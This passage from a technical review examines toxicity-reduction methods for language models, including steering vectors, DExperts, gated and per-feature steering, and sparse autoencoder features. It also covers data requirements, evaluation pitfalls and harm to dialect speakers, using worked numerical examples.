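The direction's accuracy depends on r and the number of pairs, n, only through r/n, so halving r helps as much as doubling n. Close rewrites have a low r because subtracting one activation from the other cancels their shared subject. If careful rewriting lowers r from 40 to 10, then 20 rewritten pairs give as accurate a direction as 80 loosely matched ones.

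Anyone with a small dataset can estimate r by splitting the data in half and computing a vector from each half. With m pairs in each half, the cosine c between the two vectors should be about 1/(1 + r/m), which gives r ≈ m(1/c − 1). If two halves of 16 pairs produce vectors with a cosine of 0.62, r is about 10, and the vector from all 32 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited pairs of the same kind would produce.

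### Evidence from steering other behaviours

Experiments on behaviours other than toxicity fit this calculation fairly well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly steering vectors stabilise as pairs are added, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets on personality and assistant behaviour. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 of each size, and compared their vectors with the reference.

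For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too favourable because each subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and so shared some of its noise. With this overlap, the expected cosine is √[(1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n)]. If r = 25, this is 0.92 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150, close to Braun's thresholds. For a dataset with that value of r, 32 pairs would give a cosine of only about 0.75 with the true direction.

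The number of pairs needed also depends on the behaviour. Braun found that vectors generally settled with fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer, because the differences from individual pairs pointed in more similar directions. These behaviours have a low r in the formula.

The second test measured the steered output. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite answers in an expert style and an elementary one, then varied the number of pairs used to compute the steering vector. The expertise score rose quickly, then levelled off after 100 to 150 pairs according to the plot's caption, but after 20 to 50 according to the text. Both descriptions could fit a curve like the one in the formula, which has no sharp bend. With r = 25, the cosine is 0.67 at 20 pairs, 0.82 at 50 and 0.93 at 150.

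Small datasets also limit how strongly one can steer. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) varied the number of examples and the steering strength on Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strength. With larger datasets, the trait kept getting stronger as the strength increased, and the text degraded at a higher strength than with small ones. The paper plots this result for only one behaviour, speaking as a vegan, so it needs more support.

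A possible reason, based on the calculation, is that increasing the strength multiplies the noise along with the signal. With r = 10, a vector from five pairs adds 1.41 units of noise for each unit of intended movement, compared with 0.20 for a vector from 250 pairs. If noise alone damaged the text, the highest usable strength would grow with the square root of n, so 50 times as many pairs would allow about seven times the strength. The real increase should be smaller, because strong movement in the right direction also damages text.

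Bas and Novak also noticed that the measured difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the datasets grew, while steering improved. The formula predicts this too, because noise makes a vector longer, by a factor of 1.73 with five pairs and 1.02 with 250 when r is 10. So a long vector from a few examples is not evidence of a strong effect. Across their 50 behaviours, the size of the difference was almost uncorrelated with steering success (−0.05).

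### When more examples do not help

Averaging removes only accidental differences. A consistent one, such as the polish of GPT-4's rewrites, stays in the vector. Call the average unwanted difference b. If it is at right angles to the true toxicity direction s, the cosine becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n + ‖b‖²/‖s‖²)

However many pairs there are, the cosine can't rise above 0.89 when b is half as long as s, or above 0.71 when they are equally long. The split-half check can't detect this problem, because different halves of the dataset contain the same bias and produce nearly the same vector.

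DeStein offers some evidence that this matters in practice, since changing the source of its pairs had a clearer effect than doubling their number. For someone who already has a few dozen pairs, checking them for consistent differences other than toxicity is probably a better use of time than collecting more of the same kind.

A stable direction may still steer the behaviour poorly. Braun used 250 pairs for each steering vector, which was enough for most of the vectors to stabilise, but some behaviours still responded weakly or, in many individual cases, changed in the opposite way to the one intended. Using more pairs would give a more precise estimate of the same direction without making it more effective.

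### Larger components need more examples, with exceptions

A component with many adjustable numbers can overfit by learning accidental features of its training examples. A mean-difference vector is relatively safe from this because each of its numbers is a simple average. LinEAS also learns scales, which depend on the spread of the activations, and spread is harder to estimate. For roughly bell-shaped data, the standard deviation of 32 values has a typical error of about 13%, compared with 2% for 1,024 values.

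ReFT can combine different numbers within an activation, which gives it still more freedom. On Qwen2.5-7B it had about 900,000 parameters, compared with 200,000 for LinEAS and 100,000 for ITI. With 32 sentences of each kind, it did worse than both at preserving the model's abilities, as we would expect if it were overfitting.

But a shortage of data can't fully explain ReFT's results. With 1,024 sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score after steering fell further, from 70.4% to 60.4%, and toxicity rose on three of the four models. Poorly chosen training settings are a more likely cause.

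Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much data is needed when the examples are not the only source of information. The component that Rodríguez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had 1.26 million parameters for Qwen2.5-7B, yet it removed far more toxicity than LinEAS did with the same small dataset. A toxicity classifier scored every new continuation during training, so the component learned from many more judgments than the original sentences' labels provided.

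The gate in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* is another partial exception. A classifier with thousands of weights can separate 64 training sentences perfectly by relying on noise. To prevent this, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first reduced each activation to its five main directions of variation. On held-out sentences, one direction was too few, but five or more worked about as well as the full activation. The reduction did make training much faster.

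### The full data budget

The dataset size highlighted in a paper usually includes only the examples in the final training set. Building that set, choosing settings and scoring toxicity can require much more data.

| Method | Final training set | Other data and labels |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, smallest version | about 650 toxic comments, probably as many non-toxic ones | human ratings, usually about ten per comment |
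| DeStein, GPT-2 Large | 20 pairs | 10,000 generated texts scored by Perspective; GPT-4 rewrites of 500 |
| LinEAS | 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments | human ratings; choice of layers based on test results |
| Dynamically scaled steering | 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences | toxicity labels; choice of steering strength based on test results |
| Influence weighting | 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments | 507 sets of short texts written by Claude; 100 Wikipedia extracts |
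| ProFS | up to 500 pairs | a toxic variant of each passage, generated by a language model |
| PALMS | 80 written answers | an earlier set of answers that gave poor results |
| UniDetox | 640 generated texts | 25,150 hateful statements; a search for training settings on GPT-2 XL |
| *Detoxification for LLM* | 640 rewritten statements | 18 scored versions of each, or 11,520 in all; a small model trained on toxic text |
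| Detoxifier | size not published | a toxicity scorer trained on Jigsaw comments; edits by a larger model |
| Test-time detoxification | none | about 100 tuning prompts; a toxicity scorer for every new prompt |

The choice of layers can matter as much as the training sentences. Rodríguez and colleagues tried LinEAS on two types of layer in each model and reported the type that worked best overall. On Gemma2-2B, 4.0% of TET continuations were toxic with their chosen layers and 8.8% with the alternative. They chose the layers using the same prompts they used for the published scores, so 64 sentences alone would not have been enough to reproduce the result.

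Some small datasets also rely heavily on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues needed 200 pairs for each behaviour in *VSPO*, but allowed up to five attempts to write each original answer and up to five to rewrite it. They kept only pairs that passed checks on correctness and style.

Toxicity scorers are trained on far larger datasets. The ratings in Civil Comments alone come from about 20 million human judgments. Someone working on English insults can reuse an existing scorer without labeling more data for it. For a language or kind of abuse that no scorer covers, the total amount of labeled data needed is much larger than the size of the steering training set suggests.

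Testing can also require more text than training. Suppose steering lowers the share of toxic continuations from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,100 continuations with steering and 1,100 without. A team can label 64 training sentences by hand in an afternoon, but to test the steering it must label over 2,000 continuations or use a reliable classifier.

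### Asking the model not to be toxic

Putting an instruction before every prompt requires no examples. Rodríguez and colleagues tried one such instruction on ordinary RealToxicityPrompts, and it made Gemma2-2B and both Qwen2.5 models more toxic. DeepSeek-7B's share of toxic continuations stayed about the same, at 4.2% compared with 4.3%.

On the harder TET prompts, the instruction lowered toxicity by one to four percentage points in all four models. LinEAS with 64 sentences lowered it by 6.5 to 10.4 points on the same prompts. A chat model might respond better to the instruction, and the experiment tried only one wording of it.

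### Searching for a less toxic continuation

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* introduces TIDE, a method that adjusts each prompt's embeddings separately. It needs access to those embeddings and a toxicity scorer, but no training examples and no access to the model's weights or activations.

Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that they produce. TIDE adds small random changes μUᵢ to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each changed version and scores it. From N such trials it estimates which direction makes the continuation more toxic:

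g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

It then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction and starts another round. It stops when the score falls below 0.5 or after ten rounds.

Suppose X consists of two numbers, the original score is 0.70, and μ is 0.1. A change in the direction (1, 0) raises the score to 0.75, and a change in the direction (0, 1) lowers it to 0.60. The estimate is g = ½[0.5 · (1, 0) − 1 · (0, 1)] = (0.25, −0.5). Moving against g lowers the first number and raises the second, which is consistent with both trials.

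The prompt's words stay the same throughout. When the researchers converted the adjusted embeddings back into tokens, they recovered the original prompt every time.

TIDE was tested on the 1,199 challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt. The temperature was 0.1, so the model nearly always picked its most likely token. The comparison below is for GPT-2 Large. RAD adjusts next-token probabilities using a separately trained toxicity scorer.

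| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| RAD, medium strength | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |

TIDE removed about as much toxicity as RAD with a smaller rise in perplexity. Its toxicity probability of 0.003 is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps searching until it finds text that scores below 0.5 on Perspective, which was also used to score the test outputs.

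Scoring the same continuations with Detoxify is a fairer test. At similar perplexity, TIDE's EMT was 0.114 and RAD's was 0.121. The gap was also small for Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 and 0.127) but large for Qwen3-4B (0.091 and 0.237). The reduction in toxicity therefore also appears with Detoxify, but the size of the advantage over RAD depends on the model.

Sampling more randomly makes the search harder, because the score changes from one continuation to the next even when the embeddings stay the same. At a temperature of 1.0, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of eight continuations for each trial. GPT-2 Large's EMT over 25 continuations fell from 0.912 to 0.324, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0.

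They also report a TP of exactly zero in this test. This is surprising because the stopping rule only requires the average of eight scores to be below 0.5, so one would expect at least a few of the roughly 30,000 final continuations to score above that.

TIDE requires extra computation for every prompt. In the low-temperature test, GPT-2 Large needed an average of 3.17 rounds of nine scored continuations, or nearly 30 continuations per prompt. This took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 for RAD. The researchers also used about 100 prompts that had produced very toxic text to choose the settings, trying 126 combinations on GPT-2. Those prompts may overlap with the test set.

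Anyone adopting the method will also need a replacement for Perspective. TIDE works with any scorer that returns a continuous score, but any mistakes in the scores will carry over to the search. If the scorer doesn't detect polite prejudice, the search will stop as soon as the model produces some.

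## How is the text kept fluent and relevant to the prompt?

Strong enough steering removes nearly all toxicity, but it also ruins the text. Researchers have tried several ways to preserve more quality for the same reduction in toxicity. Some methods exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Others steer only when the text looks toxic, or change only the parts of an activation that seem to represent toxicity.

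### What happens as steering gets stronger

Li and colleagues ran DeStein on GPT-2 Large at four strengths:

| Strength | EMT | TP | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.33 | 27.0 | 0.857 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.11 | 32.1 | 0.857 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.04 | 39.4 | 0.858 |
| 0.6 | 0.107 | 0.01 | 66.4 | 0.859 |

Perplexity rises faster as EMT falls. Between strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, lowering EMT by 0.1 adds about 3 points of perplexity. Between 0.3 and 0.4 it adds 11 points, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it adds 28. Diversity stays the same throughout, so it can't be used to detect the loss of fluency, since nonsense can contain as many different word pairs as good prose.

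Perplexity has already more than doubled at a strength of 0.6, where EMT is still 0.107. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that the collapse of the text does no harm in practice because it happens only after toxicity has fallen to 0.030, which is too low for readers to notice.

A steering strength that is safe for one model can also ruin the output of another. Lu and colleagues used the same settings across several models when testing the methods they compared with UniDetox. The version of DExperts in these tests omitted the non-toxic expert.

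| Method | Model | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, strength 1.8 | GPT-2 XL | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 25.9 |
| LM-Steer, same strength | OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 52.4 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.14 | Falcon-7B | 10.7 | 275.5 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 8.6 | 72.8 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 25.8 |

OPT-6.7B tolerates DExperts well but LM-Steer badly, so its robustness depends on the method. Lu and colleagues tuned DExperts for each model under a limit on perplexity and chose a strength of 1.8 for OPT-6.7B and 0.1 for GPT-2 XL. Moving a method to a new model means tuning the strength again, which requires prompts and toxicity scores beyond the training examples.

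### Keeping unlikely tokens out

The DExperts formula can inflate the probability of rare tokens. Most of a model's vocabulary makes no sense at any given point in a text, so a nonsensical token can become the most likely one.

Liu and colleagues prevent this by truncating first. They apply top-p sampling to the base model's own probabilities, discard everything outside that set, and only then add the expert and subtract the anti-expert. The order matters. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the steering strength is 2, and p is 0.9:

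| Next token | Base probability | Expert / anti-expert | Base × ratio² |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| chair | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| quorum | 0.05 | 6 | 1.80 |

"Mat" and "chair" together have a probability of 0.95, so truncating before combining the models removes "quorum" and leaves "mat" at 0.63 and "chair" at 0.37. If the program combines the models first, "quorum" has a probability of 0.65, and top-p sampling keeps it because it is the most likely token.

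Truncation also limits what steering can achieve. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.92, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the insult, so DExperts must output it.

The cutoff in UniDetox instead keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The two rules differ most when one token has most of the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and 150 others have 0.001 each. Top-p sampling keeps 50 of the unlikely tokens to reach a total of 0.9, and steering could make any of them more likely. The one-tenth rule has a cutoff of 0.085, so it keeps only the leading token. When the probability is spread evenly over 50 tokens, at 0.02 each, the one-tenth rule keeps all 50.

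Text-generation software offers this cutoff as min-p sampling, with an adjustable fraction in place of 0.1. After the cutoff, min-p samples from the remaining tokens according to the model's own probabilities, while UniDetox samples according to the ratio between the original model's probabilities and those of its toxic copy. The Detoxifier's CW-cutoff also compares each token with the most likely one, and it appears to be the same as min-p sampling.

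In Shang and colleagues' comparison with top-p sampling, this cutoff accounted for nearly half of the Detoxifier's improvement in perplexity over unsteered GPT-2 XL text. The base model might also have improved with the same cutoff.

The evidence on the exact fraction is poor. Lu and colleagues compared 0.1 with 0.05 and concluded that the choice rarely matters much, but they also changed the number of training steps from 5,000 to 2,000. At 0.05, their printed toxicity, perplexity and diversity scores for GPT-2 XL are identical to those for OPT-6.7B, presumably because of a copying error. The other two models show no clear pattern. The looser cutoff lowered Falcon-7B's perplexity from 31.6 to 14.9 but raised LLaMA2-7B's from 9.0 to 10.3.

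### Steering only when the text looks toxic

A fixed steering vector changes harmless text as much as toxic text. In the DeStein experiments, perplexity rose by 39% on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, going from 24.9 to 34.6 on the non-toxic ones. For OPT-6.7B, it doubled on non-toxic prompts. Some increase after a toxic prompt is reasonable, because a polite turn after an insult is less predictable than another insult, but steering has little benefit on harmless prompts. Li and colleagues suggest adding a toxicity classifier to determine when to steer.

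Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the current activation with a direction that represents the unwanted content. It steers only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, varies the strength continuously for each token. It uses three small sets of sentences:

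- The source set shows the behaviour to avoid, such as toxic text.
- The target set shows the behaviour to move towards.
- The control set is ordinary text that steering should leave alone.

The source and target sets determine how to steer, with any existing method. The source and control sets train a gate that determines how much. At each layer the gate is

g(h) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the token's activation, θ and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS uses

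(1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

For a steering vector v with strength λ, this simplifies to h + λ · g(h) · v. Suppose λv is (−2, 1). A token with θ · h + b = 2 has a gate value g(h) of 0.88 and moves by (−1.76, 0.88), while a token with θ · h + b = −3 has a gate value of 0.05 and hardly moves.

The individual tokens have no labels, and a toxic sentence may begin harmlessly. The gate is therefore trained on the average activation of each sentence, although it is later applied to one token at a time. If steering in an early layer has already moved a token away from the toxic region, the gates in later layers give it a lower value and so steer it less.

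For toxicity, the control set can be more non-toxic text. The control set matters more when the target is narrow. In one demonstration, the source set was 32 sentences about bananas, the target set was 32 refusals, and the control set was 32 sentences of similar structure about other things. When the prompt was the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, ordinary steering with CAA or ITI produced fragments of computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story under both methods, even at double strength.

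Results on bananas themselves were mixed. After a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, gated LinEAS wrote about apples and pears and gated ITI wrote about cheese, but gated CAA produced a garbled passage about a text file. The gate protects text that needs no steering, but it cannot improve the steering itself.

For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at equal cost. For each one they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. The figures are the percentage of toxic output on the TET prompts:

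| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate helped in all nine comparisons, usually by a quarter or more. This is good evidence that much of the quality loss from uniform steering is avoidable. The paper also claims that DSAS beats the other conditional methods, but its table supports this less well. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST left less toxicity than gated ITI or gated LinEAS, and it scored higher on MMLU than any gated method.

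Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and LinEAS together, adding a penalty for changing control sentences:

total loss = LinEAS loss + γ · average of ‖steered − original‖² over the control set

Without the penalty, the gates drift towards 1 for every token, since nothing in the LinEAS loss discourages steering. Training with the penalty reduced the share of toxic output on Gemma2-2B to between 0.9% and 1.6%, depending on the form of the gate, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than the separately trained gate.

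### Steering only some of the numbers

When a gate opens, the program adds the whole vector, which also changes numbers in the activation that have nothing to do with toxicity. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) therefore add two tests to CAST or DSAS to decide separately for each number whether to change it.

The first test is done once, in advance. For each number d, the program estimates how often a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. This share, called AUROC, is 0.5 if the number carries no information and 0 or 1 if it separates the two sets perfectly. Chance alone makes it vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

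σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂)]

for n₁ toxic and n₂ non-toxic examples. The program keeps the number only if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5.

The second test runs for every token. The program models each number's values with one bell curve for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and it steers the number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose a number averages 3 in toxic text and 1 in non-toxic text, with equal spread. The steering vector's value is then 1 − 3 = −2. If the number is 2.5, it is closer to the toxic average, so steering at full strength moves it to 0.5. If the number is instead 0.5, the program leaves it unchanged. Without this test, steering would push it to −1.5, well below its usual value in non-toxic text.

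The complete update is

h + α · g(h) · (m₁ × m₂ × v)

where g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS, v is the steering vector, and m₁ and m₂ are 1 or 0 for each number depending on whether it passes the two tests. Fereidouni and colleagues measured toxicity on 5,000 continuations of toxic prompts, with the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison:

| Method | Toxic, Gemma-3 4B (%) | Toxic, Qwen-3 1.7B (%) |
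|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with both tests | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with the per-token test only | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both tests | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Most of the gain came from checking each number's current value. Selecting informative numbers in advance helped further on Gemma-3 but made DSAS slightly worse on Qwen-3.

The result of 0.48% is a little optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the factor of 7 using this same combination of model, method and task. But factors from 5 to 9 gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the improvement over plain DSAS does not depend on choosing exactly 7.

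The first test is a bigger obstacle for small datasets because it gets stricter with fewer examples. Both tests used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples. With 32 of each, σ₀ would be 0.073 and 7σ₀ would be 0.51. AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5, so the first test would reject every number and steering would do nothing. With 100 of each, a number would need an AUROC above 0.79 or below 0.21 to pass. The second test has no such threshold and could work with fewer examples, but the paper does not try this.

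### Steering single features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to steer narrowly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x ≈ Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction in activation space for one feature, and many features respond to something a person can name. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

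Choosing the features took very little data. The researchers ran a list of swear words and insults through each autoencoder, noted which features responded most strongly or most often, and discarded those whose published descriptions were unrelated to toxicity. This left three to eight features per layer. Training the autoencoders takes a great deal of text, however, so the method needs little data only for models that already have them.

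To steer, they subtract a feature's direction from the activation. The amount is a steering strength between 0.5 and 2.5, multiplied by the highest value the feature reached in the autoencoder's training data. They compared three rules for when to do so:

- Constant steering changes every token.
- Per-input steering changes every token of a text if any token activates the feature.
- Per-token steering changes only the tokens that activate it.

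On GPT-2 Small, constant steering at layer 5 with a strength of 2 brought toxicity on the 1,199 challenging prompts close to zero. But GPT-4o-mini, which rated 250 continuations for each setting, judged nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the low toxicity means little. The text probably becomes incoherent because the feature is zero for most tokens, so subtracting 1.5 times its maximum creates an activation unlike any the model normally produces.

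Conditional steering kept far more of GPT-2's text at least partly fluent, but toxicity was also higher, especially with the per-token rule. Its toxicity scores were 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the per-input rule's.

Gemma behaved differently. Constant steering lowered toxicity to 0.11 at the highest strength and left about as many continuations fluent as before, so conditional steering had little damage to prevent. Per-input steering at layer 20 increased the share of incoherent text at the highest strength. Goyal and colleagues note that Gemma is larger and that its autoencoders use a different activation function, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

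A feature can evidently be too specific to remove toxicity by itself. Steering Gemma with the best single feature from an autoencoder with about 65,000 features left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than using an autoencoder with 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had split the concept among several features. Subtracting all of the toxic features together reduced the difference to 0.01.

### When lower perplexity means worse text

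Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity even though it reads badly. If a scoring model gives each of 20 varied tokens a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If the text instead repeats itself after five tokens, and the model gives each of the remaining 15 a probability of 0.8, the perplexity falls to 2.5.

In UniDetox, OPT-6.7B repeated itself much more at the higher learning rate, even though its perplexity improved from 17.3 to 10.6. Dist-2, the share of distinct word pairs, fell from 0.41 to 0.27. The paper's summary describes fluency as maintained with only a minor effect on diversity, which is hard to reconcile with a one-third drop in Dist-2.

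Perplexity also cannot detect repetition across continuations, because the scoring model scores each one separately. If all 25 continuations of a prompt were the same well-written sentence, their perplexity would still be low. In the same experiments, putting a long safety instruction before each prompt barely changed Falcon-7B's perplexity, from 10.7 to 11.8, but diversity (Dist-3) fell from 0.46 to 0.19. Perplexity and diversity need to be read together, and even then both can look normal for text that is unrelated to its prompt. In the sample outputs that Tian and colleagues print for their calibration model, the same continuation appears after two unrelated prompts.

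### Why DExperts has two very different perplexities

Liu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 32.4 for DExperts on GPT-2 Large, but Li and colleagues got 74.4 when they ran it again for comparison with DeStein. Half of the prompts in the second test were toxic, but that doesn't account for most of the difference, since perplexity on the non-toxic prompts alone was still 67.0. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

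The scoring method is not responsible, since unsteered GPT-2 Large scored about the same on non-toxic prompts in the original study (25.5) and the rerun (24.9). Li and colleagues list three full-sized models for DExperts, so they did not leave out the non-toxic expert either.

The order of truncation is a plausible cause. Li and colleagues say they used the same top-p settings for all methods. If their program applied top-p sampling after combining the three models, unlikely tokens could have become eligible for sampling again. The rerun's text did contain a slightly larger share of distinct words, with a Dist-1 of 0.62 instead of 0.58.

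That can't be the whole explanation, however, because a copy of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on clean documents also did worse in the rerun, with a perplexity of 42.9 on non-toxic prompts instead of 31.2. That method uses only one model, so it can't have combined models in the wrong order.

A few extreme texts may have raised the average perplexity. Papers usually report the mean over all continuations. If 99 continuations have a perplexity of 30 and one has 4,000, the mean is about 70, while the median is 30 and better describes the typical text. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues noticed that occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity caused PPLM's poor average.

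DeStein appears more fluent than DExperts, scoring 37.8 against 74.4 (lower is better), but the DExperts score comes from a rerun that did not reproduce the original result. With the original score of 32.4, DExperts would look slightly more fluent than DeStein, which scored 34.6 on the same kind of prompt.

### What accuracy tests miss

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can detect serious damage, as they did with CAA, but a good score doesn't show that the model can still write.

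Accuracy tests are a poor substitute for reading a steered model's output, as the sparse autoencoder study shows. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small seven accuracy tests under constant steering at a strength of 2.5, which made nearly all of its continuations incoherent. The scores stayed about the same, with the largest drop about 6% on a test of yes-or-no questions. They infer that steering leaves the model's knowledge intact and mainly disrupts its choice of replacement words. A simpler explanation may also apply. GPT-2 Small does little better than guessing on many such tests, so its scores had little room to fall.

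Perplexity on Wikipedia text has a similar limitation when a method steers conditionally. Wikipedia is rarely toxic, so the gates in DSAS and GAPS stay mostly closed and perplexity hardly changes, however badly steering affects the text when they open. The test is a fair check on whether ordinary text survives, but it doesn't measure the fluency of steered continuations, and the main comparisons for DSAS and GAPS don't score it either. This omission is more serious because closed gates let researchers steer more strongly within the same perplexity limit.

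### Relevance to the prompt

A continuation can be grammatical, varied and harmless without following from its prompt. One of DeStein's published samples continues a sentence about polite people who "treat you like an idiot" with "and will be on your tail", then turns to people losing interest in their individual interest. The continuation makes little sense, yet it has the lowest toxicity score of the eight versions shown.

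DeStein's low relevance score in the tests by Shang and colleagues fits this sample. But that score is a cosine similarity, which mostly reflects shared subject matter, so a continuation that repeated the prompt would score close to 1. A method may also score lower because it changes the subject after a toxic prompt, which can be desirable.

Language models can judge relevance more directly if the question is well designed. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between text from DeStein and DExperts, considering both toxicity and relevance. It usually chose DeStein's, but a single choice can't show whether that text was less toxic or fitted the prompt better. The printed instructions also put DeStein's text first every time. Language models that act as judges can favour one position, and the paper does not mention swapping the order.

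### What readers noticed

Liu and colleagues collected human ratings for 960 comparisons, a quarter of which were between DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 Large. Raters found the two equally fluent, even though steering had raised perplexity. They judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic, by ten percentage points. The small margin is unsurprising because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are not toxic even without steering.

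With 240 comparisons, a gap of up to about ten points could be due to chance, so a modest loss of fluency could have gone unnoticed. Still, this is the best evidence that moderate steering does not noticeably worsen short texts, and it suggests that a 25% rise in perplexity is tolerable.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues used the DExperts formula with models trained on film reviews to turn negative prompts towards positive continuations. Raters found the steered text more fluent and more on topic than GPT-2's, although its perplexity on the automatic tests was worse, at 45.8 compared with 29.3 for GPT-2. The raters answered all the questions about each pair of continuations together, so a continuation's pleasant tone may have raised its marks for fluency.

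### Twenty tokens is a short test

Liu, Lu, Li, Goyal and their colleagues all judged continuations of at most 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. Many problems appear only in longer text. If steering has a 1% chance of making the text go wrong at each token, 18% of 20-token continuations will go wrong, but 87% of 200-token answers will. With a 0.1% chance per token, 2% of the short texts and 18% of the long ones would go wrong. Once a text has gone wrong, the base model continues from the damaged part, just as it does after a toxic word.

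Short tests also leave little room for repetition to build up, and they cannot show whether an argument or story holds together over several paragraphs. The comparison of Aligner with the larger models it corrects used whole answers and summaries, which a one-billion-parameter correction model clearly made worse. Steering vectors and small experts could cause different problems in text of that length, so ratings of 20-token continuations are not evidence about essays or long chat replies.

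## Does the reduction hold for other topics, speakers and models?

Thirty-two toxic sentences and thirty-two harmless ones can't cover every form of hostility or every way that people talk. A component trained on so little data may suppress harmless speech that resembles its toxic examples. It may also fail on kinds of toxicity, languages or models that its developers never tested. The harm to dialect speakers and minority groups is the best documented of these problems, although the main studies of it used large datasets.

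### Dialect and the names of minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium. They fine-tuned it on non-toxic comments, steered it with GeDi, steered it with PPLM (which adjusts activations using a toxicity classifier), and filtered its output by keeping the least toxic of ten continuations. All four used labels from Civil Comments.

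They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in mainstream English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned a minority. Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English, and with strong GeDi steering it was nearly 400 times as high.

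Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. But crowdworkers also saw a difference in the text itself when they compared steered continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. The steered text was less toxic, but its quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after mainstream ones. Raters who don't know the dialect may misjudge its fluency, so their judgments of topic are probably more reliable.

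In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained others on the same text after removing documents that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model was worse than the unfiltered one at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was greatest for marginalised groups. For example, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about women.

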